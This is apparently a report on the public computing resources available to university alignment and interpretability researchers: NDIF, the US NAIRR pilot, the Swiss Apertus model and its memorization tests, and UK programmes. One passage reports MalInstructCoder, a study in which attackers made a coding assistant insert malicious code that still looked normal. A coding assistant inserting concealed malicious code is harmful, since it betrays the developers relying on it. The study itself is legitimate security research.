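NDIF runs on a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported several of the researchers who built it. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 GPUs, a modest number for the whole country: one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each, an older and smaller GPU. They belong to Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois.

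The 2024 paper instead named NCSA's newer machine, DeltaAI, as the main hardware, as did NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* in 2026. NDIF may have moved to DeltaAI, or it may use both machines. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists 152 nodes with four 96 GB GPUs each, so three nodes could hold Llama 3.1 405B.

According to NCSA, each of Delta's H200s has 141 GB of memory, which gives NDIF's largest server 1,128 GB. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 972 GB of that, which doesn't leave enough room for Llama 3.1 70B. This may be why NDIF labels the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas "hot" but labels the 405-billion-parameter Llama and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 "warm". Presumably a warm model has to be loaded before anyone can use it. If so, the paper's negligible loading time doesn't apply to the models that are hardest for a university to run. The 4-bit version of Ergo would fit on the server,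 but Kimi K3 wouldn't, because it would take about 1,400 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

Access to NDIF is free. NDIF's *The Fabric* says the NSF-funded hardware is for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, while people elsewhere can run NNsight on their own machines. The server software is also public, so another university or country could build its own version. NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used the service or NNsight, but many may have used only NNsight, on small models.

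The clearest test of a borrowed theory on a model this large is the causal abstraction study of Llama 3.1 405B by Prakash and colleagues. NDIF spared them from having to load the model themselves, but they still had to leave out a finer search because of the computing time it required. A search needs many runs, and sharing the memory among users does not reduce the computing time for those runs.

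### Which tests fit on a shared model

NNsight can express gradients, changes to the parameters and even training loops, so in principle NDIF could run most of the tests that theories require, but in practice it is limited by memory. Computing gradients for all the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B would bring the total memory needed to 1,620 GB, more than the largest server holds. NDIF has one H200 server, and fine-tuning the whole model with AdamW would take 6,480 GB, enough to fill six of the eight on Delta.

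Training a small component alongside the model is much easier. Distributed alignment search trains only a rotation, so many users could in theory run it on the same copy of the model. It still needs gradients, but it doesn't have to store them for the model's parameters.

Sparse coding is difficult because of the volume of activations it requires. The 5 million tokens that Delisle and Tan used for Llama 3.1 70B produce 82 GB of activations, which take 23 minutes to transfer at 60 MB per second. A dictionary trained on 1.5 billion tokens would need 25 TB from a single layer, which would take nearly five days to transfer at the same speed. Training the dictionary on NDIF's servers would avoid the transfer but occupy GPUs that other people are waiting for.

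Singular learning theory is the theory least suited to NDIF. Its sampler changes every parameter at every step, so it needs a copy of the model that nobody else can use while it runs. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the sampler would take up half of NDIF's largest server.

### Closed models and missing data

A result from an open-weight model may not hold for a closed one. The index measures what models can do, and two models with the same score can work differently inside, especially if their developers used different data and fine-tuning. Open-weight models are therefore better for refuting a general claim than for confirming it. One clear exception in Kimi K3 would refute a theory that all large language models store information in a certain way. If the theory holds for Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo, whose developers are on different continents, it becomes more plausible for closed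 models too, but researchers would still have to test it on them.

Companies could allow that check without giving away their models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it is technically feasible for companies to offer NNsight-style access. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a position paper from the same group, presents such access as a compromise between closed and open models.

Activations can reveal parameters. If a linear layer has 8,192 inputs, anyone who saves its inputs and outputs for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens can solve for the layer's parameters, apart from rounding errors. To protect its parameters, a company would have to restrict what researchers can save, for example to summary numbers, which would rule out some of the tests.

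More GPUs don't help when a model's training data is unavailable. Yicai Global's list of what Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3 includes the parameters, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, but not the training data. Most open-weight releases also omit it. Researchers can still test causal abstraction and sparse coding with their own text, but they can't rank training documents by influence or run a retraining check. Most developers also don't publish the checkpoints needed to follow the learning coefficient through training. For these tests, a group needs a fully open model, even if it is much smaller than Kimi K3.

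## The NAIRR pilot: what a US public programme gives university groups

A group that wants to retrain a fully open model, or run a sampler that changes every parameter, needs GPUs to itself for days or weeks because it can't share one copy of the model with other people. US researchers can get GPU time through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a public programme led by NSF. The pilot gives them time on government-funded supercomputers and passes on computing time and credits from companies.

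### From safety first to science in general

Planning for NAIRR began with a federal task force in 2020. An executive order from President Biden in 2023 gave NSF 90 days to set up the resource. GovCIO Media's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January* quotes Katie Antypas, the head of NSF's advanced computing office, warning that the pilot would be "modest" at first and a proof of concept. The pilot opened in January 2024.

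The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects suited alignment research unusually well. It gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and its list of suitable aims included making models easier to interpret and making sure that they obey safety guarantees. Projects had six months. The first 35 got access in May 2024. MeriTalk reports that 27 used NSF's systems and eight used the Department of Energy's, and that the topics included the safety and security of language models.

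That priority didn't last long. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024), also from May, describes a call that lists AI safety alongside cancer treatment, power grids, manufacturing and climate. By January 2026 there were six focus areas, and the closest to alignment combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery. A test of causal abstraction or sparse coding still fits under interpretability, but it has to compete with projects from many more fields.

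The pilot has grown quickly. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, a 2025 post by Voltage Park, a cloud company that takes part in the pilot, reported more than 440 research projects. By September 2026, NSF had counted over 800 since the launch.

NSF announced a permanent operations centre that same month. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the centre's budget as $35 million over five years. The duties it lists include running a single national portal, coordinating the providers, training users and moving parts of the pilot into a lasting service, but not buying GPUs.

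### How a group applies

Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, explain the process for an ordinary research project:

1. The group sends in a request of up to three pages, at any time of year.
2. At least two reviewers read it. Reviews happen about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th.
3. A committee with a representative from every provider matches the successful requests to machines or credits. It can reduce the amount or choose a different machine.
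4. Successful groups hear within three months.
5. Getting accounts and access takes another one to three weeks, and the group must use its allocation within 12 months.
6. The group reports on its progress and makes its results openly available.

Everyone on the project, including the lead researcher, must work through an eligible organization in the United States, but they don't need US citizenship to use most of the machines. Universities, non-profits and small companies with federal grants qualify, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The rule on open results suits this kind of research, since a theory test is worth much less if nobody else can repeat it. But the rule would have prevented an arrangement like the one between the Toronto researchers and Anthropic if the models had to stay secret.

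Research is one of four project types:

| Type | Purpose | Application | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | most research work | up to three pages | answer within three months, then up to 12 months of use |
| Educational | courses and short training | three pages and a form | similar to research |
| Start-up | trying out one machine and measuring costs | a form and an optional page | answer within two weeks, then up to three months of use |
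| Deep partnership | close work with a particular provider, often a company | similar to research | varies by partner |

About a third of a research request is spent calculating how much compute the project needs. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to "show your math", in whatever unit the chosen machine uses, and to explain where the numbers came from. For example, the influence test on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia needs about 150 H100-hours for the ranking and 850 for the two partial retrainings. On a machine with four GPUs per node, the group would request 250 node-hours, plus storage for checkpoints and some allowance for failed runs.

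The reviewers will want to know how the group got 850. The figure comes from timings by Khandelwal and colleagues on a well-tuned setup, and an untuned run can take several times as long. A group that had never trained a model of this size could easily run out of hours halfway through the second run.

Reviewers also look for experience "at similar scales", which is a problem for a group that is applying because it has never had the hardware for it. The start-up projects are a sensible answer, because a student could use one to time a few hundred training steps, work out how much compute the full project needs and cite the measurement in the full request. Start-up projects were new in January 2026, so applicants in the first two years presumably had to get their measurements elsewhere.

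### The machines

In January 2026 the pilot offered H100-class GPUs on five federally supported systems:

| System | Operator | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications | 456 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
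| Total | | 1,360 |

The total may be slightly out of date. NCSA's own figures for DeltaAI come to 608 GPUs, which would bring the total to about 1,500. There are also several hundred older A100s, including 400 on Delta and 360 on Indiana University's Jetstream-2, and some unusual hardware such as Cerebras systems and Intel's Gaudi chips. Most interpretability software is written for Nvidia GPUs, so a group that can't use anything else should say so in its request.

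NAIRR projects share these machines with researchers in other fields, many of whom get access through ACCESS, NSF's general programme for allocating supercomputer time. Running nonstop for a year, the 1,360 GPUs would supply about 11.9 million GPU-hours. The pilot has supported roughly 300 projects a year, so even if they had the machines to themselves, each would get a little under 40,000 GPU-hours, about what four H100s produce in a year. A typical academic in the 2024 survey already had four GPUs, though rarely H100s.

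This average is crude, because some projects use only company credits or older GPUs, which leaves more for the others, and the outside users take a share that isn't given in the slides. But with over 800 projects to serve, the programme can't give all of them much more computing time than a well-equipped group already has.

More hardware is coming. Georgia Tech is opening a supercomputer called Nexus with $20 million from NSF. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer* reports that Nexus will support NAIRR and that at least 90% of its capacity will go to researchers around the country. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are partnerships between states, universities, companies and philanthropists. At the price Texas A&M was paying for its new system, that would buy about 1,700 GPUs, somewhat more than the pilot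 has now, but the hubs also have to pay for data and training, so the real number will be lower.

### What the companies contribute

Company offers vary more than the federal ones. In January 2026 Microsoft Azure, IBM and Voltage Park were offering cloud computing, while offers from three of the largest names in the field, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, were on pause and unavailable to new applicants. Dahan and colleagues don't give a reason for the pauses. A group planning a two-year project can't count on a donation that the donor may suspend.

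Anthropic and OpenAI were also on the list, under services that run models for users. Credits for these services are useful for debate experiments. The list doesn't include access to either company's activations or gradients, so the credits don't help with testing the other four theories.

Voltage Park's contribution is the easiest to measure, because the company states it in hours: one million on H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, that comes to

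10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This would train two models with 70 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with some time left over. At the same ratio, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 8.1 trillion tokens and, by the 6PD formula, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 14 times the donation. All 1,360 federal GPUs together would need about 14 months for that run.

If the largest training runs have doubled every five months since Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, the rate Allen and Taufer give for notable models, they are now around fifty times bigger. One million H100-hours would then be less than a thousandth of a frontier run. The companies don't publish their figures, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but even with any plausible correction, a university could not train at frontier scale through NAIRR.

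### What one allocation is enough for

Few sources state the size of an individual allocation. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reports that Hegde's project on vision models received 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta. If all of these were on A100s, they are equivalent to about 16,000 H100-hours by the chips' advertised speeds. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* counts two A100-hours as one H100-hour, which would make the allocation equivalent to 25,000 H100-hours.

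Illinois Computes also provides a second reference point, though for ACCESS instead of NAIRR. Requests for less than 11,250 H100-hours on DeltaAI go through the two smaller ACCESS tiers, which release half of the time at first and the rest when the group has used it and asks for more. Anything above that counts as a large request. An allocation of 20,000 H100-hours is therefore a substantial one. Here is how far it would go on some of the tests costed in earlier sections:

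| Test | H100-hours | Times it fits into 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A day of activation swaps on Llama 3.1 405B | 104 | 190 |
| Reduced repeat of Ji and colleagues' study on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia | 500 | 40 |
| Influence ranking and two partial retrainings, same model | 1,000 | 20 |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch | 4,100 | 5 |
| Full alignment search on a 70-billion-parameter model | 17,000 | 1 |
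| Retraining check on the last 7% of training, 70 billion parameters | 29,000 | 0.7 |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch | 410,000 | 0.05 |

One good allocation covers any of the activation tests, on models as large as the machine can hold. It also covers gradients and fine-tuning, as well as retraining at up to about 7 billion parameters, but it is far too small for training at 70 billion. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a NAIRR project near the upper end of this range, run by Joey Hejna, a PhD student working on robots. Hejna says that good vision-language models usually have at least 7 billion parameters and that his project would be impossible without the GPU-hours.

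Hegde's 50,000 GPU-hours equal about six A100s running for a year, compared with the four GPUs a typical group has. The group could also use the hours on many more GPUs at once, such as 64 for a month. This is often the main benefit for tests on large models, because a 405-billion-parameter model needs 13 H100s at once and won't fit on four GPUs.

### What the projects have studied

Two years into the pilot, NSF described five projects. Two apply AI to other fields, one to recognize crop pests and the other to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make a coding assistant insert malicious code while its output still looked normal. They found that such attacks were a real risk. Cornell's KnotGym, which had a start-up allocation, tests AI systems on tying and untying knots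 in a simulation. The systems managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex.

The fifth project is NDIF, the shared service on which Prakash and colleagues tested causal abstraction with Llama 3.1 405B. It is the only one of the five directly connected to a borrowed theory. NSF says that NDIF uses NAIRR resources, but it isn't clear whether this experiment did.

MalInstructCoder is safety research, but it shows that an attack works and doesn't test a general theory of how models learn or compute. KnotGym measures an ability.

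Five examples that an agency picked for a news story are a poor sample of 800 projects and can't show how many of the others tested a theory. The pilot publicly posts each project's title, abstract and lead researcher, so someone could count them by picking out the alignment and interpretability projects and looking up which models they used. That would be more informative than the totals of projects or students that NSF tends to report.

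### Complaints, and what the programme has done about them

The most obvious complaint is that the allocations are small compared with what companies use. Antypas had more or less conceded this before the launch, and the pilot can fairly be called a proof of concept. Whether the size matters depends on the theory being tested. An allocation of 20,000 H100-hours is plenty for causal abstraction. For influence functions, the same amount can produce scores for a large model, but it leaves far too little compute to check them by retraining.

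NAIRR now promises a slower decision than it did in 2024, when applicants could expect one within a month, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The limit is now three months, and access can take up to three weeks more, so a group could wait nearly four months. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so a group that applied for time to study K2.6 might have got it after K3 came out. This delay is tolerable when testing a theory about language models in general, but worse for a PhD student with a conference deadline. The two-week start-up projects help only if the whole experiment is small.

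A NAIRR allocation is also little help to researchers who would rather hire people than buy compute, as many in CSET's survey would. NAIRR provides computing resources, so groups have to find money for salaries elsewhere. That has become harder. According to Allen and Taufer, NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

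Applicants to the programme can ask for support from a provider's staff, there are monthly office hours, and the operations centre will add training and documentation. This should be enough to get existing code running on an unfamiliar machine, but a group that needs a version of EK-FAC for a model split across four nodes will probably still have to hire someone to write it.

Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the United States, made up about 71% of users of national computing systems and used about three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, and some of the imbalance must reflect where people do this kind of work. Allen and Taufer argue more broadly that applying takes time and effort, which is hardest on faculty who teach a lot and have no administrative help. NAIRR deserves some credit for requiring only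 a three-page request, which is short by the standards of federal funding. But the request must include an accurate estimate of GPU-hours, and the people best able to produce one are mostly at places that already have GPUs.

The mission's breadth is harder to fix because it is deliberate. NSF wants the resource to serve all of science, and Bruch reports that the operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NAIRR's stated goals still include interpretability, security and trust. Alignment researchers nearly had a reserved share of the machines in early 2024, but if they want one now, they would have to persuade NSF to set it up.

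### The bill to make it permanent

Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. In July 2023, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the CREATE AI Act to do so, but that version cleared a Senate committee and went no further. Senators Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Booker introduced a new version on 29 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026).

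The House has made more progress. On 25 June its science committee voted 29 to 0 for a NAIRR bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him as worrying that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

The NAIRR bill, which a committee approved unanimously, began as one part of a 269-page draft. The draft also included a three-year ban, which Congress could renew, on state regulation of how companies build AI models. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of them had reached the House floor on 17 September, and that Obernolte said they might be recombined for a vote in December. If they are, the NAIRR bill could fail because of the dispute over state laws, even though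 hardly anyone opposes NAIRR itself.

The November elections made a December deal less likely. Democrats won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte's Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the safety part of the package and might go ahead without him. At the start of December there was no sign of a floor vote on NAIRR. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill has had sponsors in both parties from the beginning, so a new majority won't necessarily hurt its chances.

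Over the next year or two, the separate awards that keep the service and the machines running matter more to a university group than the law does. The operations centre has funding until about 2031, but NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and even a permanent NAIRR would depend on Congress for its budget each year. A group could reasonably plan a 12-month test around the pilot now, but it would be risky to design a five-year programme of retraining experiments that relies on the same GPUs.

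## Public supercomputers and models trained by universities

A typical NAIRR allocation is far too small to train a model with 70 billion parameters, but two Swiss universities have trained one on a public supercomputer. This let them decide before training what text would go into the training data and how often it would appear, which nobody can do with a company's open-weight model.

### What a finished model can't show

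A theory of memorization might predict that a model will recite a page of a novel word for word after seeing it 30 times in training, but not after three. Outsiders who have only the finished parameters can't test this prediction, because they don't know how often the page occurred in the training data. Theories about how an ability forms have a similar problem, because the final parameters don't show when the ability appeared.

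A fully open model's checkpoints help researchers find when a change occurred during training, and its data show which texts it trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) includes presence in the training data in its definition of memorization, since a model can memorize only what it trained on. Researchers who know the training data can also run negative controls, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. They run the same test on text the model never saw, and any memorization the test finds there is a false positive.

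But these records describe a single training run. To learn how a document affected the model, a group has to change the data and train again, as researchers do when they check influence functions by retraining. With a fully open model, the group can restart training from a checkpoint, but if it wants to change something from the beginning, it has to do the whole training run itself.

University groups that train their own model can also plant texts in the training data. They randomly assign passages to appear once, eight times or 128 times, then compare the sets after training. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the sets should come from the number of exposures. A single training run can include thousands of these small experiments.

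### Apertus

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of Alps, the centre's new supercomputer, triggered the decision to build Apertus. Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-type GPU with an ordinary processor.

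Both models were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, or about 210 tokens per parameter for the large model and 1,900 for the small one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the large model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 6.3 × 10^24 that the 6PD formula gives. The run used 2,048 GPUs at first and 4,096 later, for a total of about 6 million GPU-hours. Each GPU therefore averaged about 3.1 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, somewhat less than the 4 × 10^14 assumed for an H100 in earlier sections.

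The 6 million GPU-hours don't include failures, downtime and slow early runs. The team estimates that, with overheads, the training would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Anyone who budgets for such a run from the formula alone could need almost 50% more GPU-hours than planned.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that arose during training. Other users' jobs slowed down the shared storage, so the engineers moved the training data to faster disks. A known bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing nodes. A fault in one of Nvidia's compilers made large jobs almost certain to fail at the start, although the same code usually worked on fewer GPUs. The Apertus report names about a hundred people, including many of the centre's engineers. A university group with the same GPU-hours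 but without such staff would probably have failed.

The team released the parameters, intermediate checkpoints, training code, evaluation software and scripts that rebuild the training data, all under permissive licences. So that the model would comply with European rules on data, the team removed web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and tried to stop the model from reproducing the remaining pages word for word.

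### The Goldfish loss, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

The team used the Goldfish loss to keep the model from reciting its training text. The loss is a training method, not a borrowed theory, but it leads to a clear prediction, and university researchers have tested it on models of several sizes, up to 70 billion parameters.

It comes from the University of Maryland, where Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the usual training loss so that some tokens don't count:

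L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts toward the loss and 0 if it is masked, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Masked tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each masked token without that training, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

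The mask has to cover the same tokens each time the passage appears, because otherwise the model would learn every token from one copy or another. For each token, the method computes a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input, from the few tokens just before it. If the hash is below a threshold, that token is masked.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999. The model recites 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time (0.999^256). If the loss masks a third of the tokens and the model gives those a probability of 0.95, the rate of perfect recitation falls to 1%. Apertus masks only one token in 50, and with the same probabilities the rate would still be 60%. If the probability for masked tokens were only 0.3, the rate would fall to about 0.2%. Such light masking should therefore work much better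 on novels than on legal boilerplate, where the next word is easy to guess.

The Maryland team ran two main tests. In the first, it trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each article 100 times. In the second, it trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, which included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues at ETH Zurich and EPFL then used Alps to train models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with and without the Goldfish loss (*Positional Fragility in LLMs*, 2025). They planted passages from old books between one and 128 times in 83 billion tokens of training data. They scored each model's continuation of a passage by the share of the original's tokens it reproduced in order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18.

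| Model | Tokens masked | With the Goldfish loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, further training | 1 in 4 | recites 0 of 100 articles | recites 84 of 100 |
| 1.1 billion, from scratch | 1 in 3 or 4 | close to a model that never saw the passages | recites some passages exactly |
| 8 billion, from scratch | 1 in 50 | below 0.4 after 128 exposures | above 0.95 for most passages |
| Apertus 70B, from scratch | 1 in 50 | 0.19 after 128 exposures | no such model |

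Xu and colleagues' results gave good reasons to repeat the test on a larger model. Without the Goldfish loss, their smallest model needed about 64 exposures before it recited much of a passage, the middle one 32 and the largest 16. They suggested that an unprotected model with 70 billion parameters might need only two or three, although extending the trend linearly on a logarithmic scale gives about four. Even with the Goldfish loss, memorization rose slowly with model size and number of exposures, so the protection could have failed at 70 billion parameters.

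The borrowed theory mostly held in a test on Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted book passages into the training data, then prompted the finished model with the first part of each. The model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. Longer prompts, of up to 5,000 tokens, made no real difference.

Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear across the web in slightly different forms. A different line break or an extra space changes the hash, so the mask falls on different tokens in each version and the model eventually learns every token. Hans and colleagues had foreseen this problem and advised standardizing the text before computing the hash, which might have prevented some of the failures.

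### What the 70-billion-parameter test settles

The test shows that Apertus doesn't reproduce most book passages it was trained on 128 times. It is less certain that the Goldfish loss is the reason, because nobody trained the same model without that loss.

The exposures were also much further apart than in the earlier study. In Xu and colleagues' data, a passage with 128 exposures came up about once every 650 million tokens. The Apertus team planted its first set of passages in the first 9 trillion tokens, so if it spread them evenly, a passage with 128 exposures came up about once every 70 billion tokens. The team then trained Apertus on another 6 trillion tokens, and the model may have forgotten the passages.

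Two observations suggest that forgetting is not the whole explanation. Among the most strongly memorized passages, the model recalled those from the first 9 trillion tokens better than those from the next 3 trillion, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. The model's recall of the famous works also shows that it can memorize text when the masking breaks down. But the web probably contains far more than 128 copies of the Bible, so the famous works are a poor comparison for the other passages.

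A proper control could take about 1% of the 6 million GPU-hours used for the main run. It would require training two 70-billion-parameter models, one with the Goldfish loss and one without, on the 83 billion tokens that Xu and colleagues used. Apertus trained at 723 tokens per second on each GPU, and at that speed each model would take about 32,000 GPU-hours. The two models would also test the prediction that two or three exposures are enough.

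Because the Apertus researchers planned the test before training, they could compare the model's output with known passages and exposure counts. The check took little compute. In Xu and colleagues' setup, testing one group of 500 passages on an 8-billion-parameter model took three minutes on four GPUs.

The same approach could work for the borrowed theories. A group could plant documents that state an invented fact, train a large model from scratch and check whether influence functions rank those documents highest. Yu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters, but an effect from early in the original training might be harder to trace. The group would know which documents contained the fact without retraining the model, but it would still have to retrain to measure the effect of deleting one.

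### Other fully open models, and how good they are

Universities were also central to two other fully open models that Hernández-Cano and colleagues used for comparison. Stanford leads Marin, whose model in the comparison has 8 billion parameters. Universities in Lisbon and Edinburgh are among the partners in EuroLLM, whose larger model has 22 billion. On an average of six tests that the Apertus team set aside until the end, Marin scored 47.7 and the small Apertus 45.1. EuroLLM scored 50.2, close to the 51.4 of the large Apertus, which has three times as many parameters.

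OLMo 2, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, scored 58.3, higher than any of them. Llama 3.3 70B, which is open-weight only, scored 65.8. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers, the large Apertus got 30.6% right and Llama 59.6%. Guessing gets 25%, so Apertus is of little use for studying how a model answers such questions. Researchers often can't find a model that has the ability they want to study and whose history they also know.

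A newer version hasn't changed this choice much. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July, but Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reported in September that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team continued training on a mixture of text, images and sound, with text making up about 55% of the data for the large model, so the new version isn't an independent repeat of the first run.

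### Isambard-AI and the UK's allocations

*Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a British supercomputer in Bristol, about half the size of Alps, with 5,448 of the same GH200 chips. It performs over 21 × 10^18 operations per second at 8-bit precision, using under 5 megawatts. Together with Zenith, at the University of Cambridge, it makes up the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a public service for researchers and companies. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) mentions £300 million for the first phase, which included Dawn, an earlier Cambridge machine. It also mentions a promise of £1 billion to expand the country's computing capacity twentyfold in five years.

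Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get time on it through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research:

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Duration | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | up to 3 months | researchers at UK universities, companies and other organizations |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | up to 3 months | small and medium-sized UK organizations |
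| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | projects that fit the "AI for Science" priorities |

The Gateway route suits most of the tests on activations or gradients. It would also provide just enough compute to repeat Xu and colleagues' comparison. Training their three models took 5,100 GPU-hours, so training each with and without the Goldfish loss would take about 10,200.

The upper limit of AI Open Access is far above what a typical NAIRR project seems to get. With 1.4 million GPU-hours, a group could train two or three 70-billion-parameter models at 20 tokens per parameter, or repeat the last 7% of one such model's training more than 40 times. The UK government's *AI open access call* set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, a little more than the main Apertus run used.

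Alignment researchers may not qualify for UKRI's call for compute proposals. Its *AIRR compute opportunity* names fields such as fusion energy, materials science and medicine, along with "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". A project that tests a theory of how models learn might fit the last of these, but would have to compete with projects that fit much better. The call closed on 17 July 2026, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. Neither the Gateway route nor AI Open Access provides money, so a group has to pay its engineers from another grant.

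The designers of Isambard-AI had safety research in mind, and their paper has "AI safety and trustworthiness" among its keywords. So far, though, nobody seems to have used the machine for a well-known test of any of the five borrowed theories.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research with over £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get cloud computing and API credits, as well as advice from AISI's researchers. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is the first author of the 2018 paper on debate.

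Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported a computing offer of £5 million in Amazon Web Services credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also provide compute. At an assumed price of $4 per H100-hour, the Amazon credits would buy about 1.7 million hours. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that the first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. Split equally, the credits would have given each project about 28,000 H100-hours, almost enough for one retraining check on the last 7% of a 70-billion-parameter model's training.

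The actual shares of compute are presumably very uneven, since a mathematician working on the theory of debate needs hardly any. The total is smaller than the maximum for two AI Open Access projects. But the Alignment Project pays for people as well as compute, so a group can hire the engineer it needs to use the GPUs. Researchers also don't have to present alignment work as research in another field, such as materials science.

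### One run, and the distance to the frontier

The Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model once. When it lowered the learning rate (the size of each update) at the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter model improved as expected, but the larger one showed no clear jump. The researchers suspect that they had set the learning rate too low to begin with, but they had no time to try other values on large models. Similarly, if a borrowed theory's prediction held for the smaller model and failed for the larger one, the reason could be model size, the learning rate or chance. Planted texts help only with questions that can be answered by comparing texts within the same run.

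The run was also small compared with those of leading companies. The compute figures in the table come from the 6PD formula, except for the Apertus team's own figure for its large model and the frontier figure, which is an extrapolation.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' largest model | 8 billion | 83 billion | 4 × 10^21 | 1,700 times less |
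| Largest Pythia model | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 310 times less |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | the same |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5 times more |
| Largest runs in late 2026 | not public | not public | about 2 × 10^27 | roughly 300 times more |

The last row relies on the earlier rough estimate of fiftyfold growth since Llama 3.1. If that is about right, a frontier run uses roughly 300 times as much compute as Apertus, which used roughly 300 times as much as the largest Pythia model. At the speed of the Apertus run, all 10,752 GPUs in Alps would need about 18 years to complete a frontier run.
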